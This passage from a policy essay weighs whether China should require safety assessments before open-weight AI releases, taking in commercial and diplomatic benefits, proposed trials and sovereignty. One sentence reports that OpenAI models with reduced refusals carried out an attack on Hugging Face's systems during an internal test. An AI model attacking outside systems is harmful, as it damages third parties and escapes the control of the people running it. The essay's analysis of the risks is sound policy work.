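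Webster had wondered whether Chinese officials would accept the release of a model as capable as Mythos. By this measure they did, though they may not have known it, because the British result came out about a month after Moonshot published the weights. An assessment before the upload would have let them decide with that information. Moonshot had also promised little. Its stated aim was to avoid extending the "absolute frontier of cyber capability", which includes closed American models, so a company could keep that promise and still release an open model far better at hacking than any before it.

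The leading American models are closed, so their developers can learn what a model is able to do, but not what happens when thousands of anonymous people can use it without filters. That will probably be seen first with Chinese open models, and American experience offers little warning of dangers that come from openness itself.

Six months is also far too short to write an AI law, which has been on the State Council's agenda since 2023. Officials can act much faster through less formal measures, as when the ministries made registration compulsory the same day they announced it. But they need tests and testers ready before a dangerous model arrives, which is a good argument for requiring assessments now and leaving refusals for later.

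Open release also brings China benefits that strict control would put at risk. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said in an interview cited by Cheung and Wang that publishing a model makes a company famous and helps it sell other services. Li also said that Americans would not accept a Chinese company's API unless the company was open. The diplomatic gains are just as important to Beijing. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, 29 countries signed on as founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose main attraction is access to Chinese models. DW reported that Xi Jinping criticised the "overextension" of national security in his speech there, which would make broad restrictions at home awkward to explain.

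Defenders also benefit from skilled open models, as Hugging Face's security team did after the July attack on its systems. According to Times Higher Education, OpenAI later acknowledged that its models had carried out the attack with their refusals reduced for an internal test. A ban on skilled open models would therefore have hampered the defenders without affecting the attacker.

Some Chinese researchers favour light regulation. Zheng and Li, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, want the government to tolerate some failed experiments and to respect each institution's choice between open and closed models. They cite a familiar Chinese complaint that control kills a field and letting go brings chaos. To avoid both, they propose a combination of incentives and rules that sets a minimum safety standard while leaving room to innovate.

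Some developers already take precautions voluntarily. Moonshot filtered its data, and DeepSeek now requires a separate approval before it publishes weights. But both companies could drop these precautions if a less careful rival took their customers. A legal duty to assess large models would hold the rival to the same minimum, and would add little work for the careful companies because they already do most of what it would require.

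The benefits Webster describes also depend on circumstances. Companies may close their models for commercial reasons, as Alibaba did with the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 earlier in 2026. *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* similarly finds that the Chinese commitment to openness is real but depends on conditions that may not last. Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that China might come to judge models near the level of Mythos too dangerous to release openly. K3.1 Pro is an early sign that officials had not yet reached that view in November.

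### What evidence would settle the disputed facts?

Much of the disagreement about control is over how much risk a new release adds. The most direct evidence would come from trials that gave similar groups the same difficult task, one with the new model, one with the best model already available for download, and one with no AI. For biology, the task could be a harmless procedure that needs the same skills as a dangerous one.

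Such trials have to be large if success is rare. Suppose 2% of amateurs succeed without AI and 5% succeed with the new model. Researchers would need nearly 600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Few laboratories could arrange this for every release, so regulators will usually have to rely on written tests and simulations, and use occasional large trials to check how well those work.

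If investigators regularly recorded which model a cyberattacker had used, regulators could see whether attacks by less skilled people increased after a major release. A rise would not prove that the release caused it, because defences and closed models change at the same time. But if attackers rarely used the newest open models, Webster's view that skill and resources matter more than the model would look much stronger.

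People also disagree about whether assessments predict misuse. A regulator could test this on models already public. One team would spend a few weeks assessing a model as it would before a release, without knowing what happened later. A second team would spend several months retraining the model and building tools around it. If the second team regularly found serious abilities that the first had missed, Liu Dayiheng of Alibaba would be right that grades are unreliable, and regulators would need wider safety margins or fewer open releases. If the two teams mostly agreed, a short check would be worth having.

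The drawbacks of control are easier to measure. The commerce ministry's registration system could record how long each open release waits, how often officials ask for more documents and how many companies move their releases abroad. If most registrations take less than a week, as those of DeepSeek and MiniMax seem to have done, there would be much less reason to fear delays. An assessment would take longer than registration, so the ministry would need to trial that too.

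### Safety, growth and sovereignty

Better evidence would still leave people disagreeing about what to do, because they weigh safety and growth differently. Suppose everyone accepted that a model had a 1% chance of contributing to a major attack on hospitals, and that publishing it would save thousands of small companies a lot of money. Someone who put safety first would keep the weights closed, while someone who cared most about growth might publish them and spend part of the gains on better hospital security.

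Sovereignty could be a reason for either open or restricted release, because officials could free Chinese institutions from foreign suppliers by publishing the model or by giving the files only to selected Chinese users.

Official language doesn't rank these aims. Webster traces Xi's call for both openness and control to a 2014 formula, in which development is the foundation of security and security is a precondition for development. The Chinese word for security usually also means safety, so an official can endorse the formula while thinking of hackers, weapons, foreign rivals or the stability of the state. Webster concludes that Beijing accepts the tension between the two goals and has not decided exactly how to balance them. The October draft fits that reading, because it would require a licence for large models but grant it almost automatically when a developer publishes the weights.
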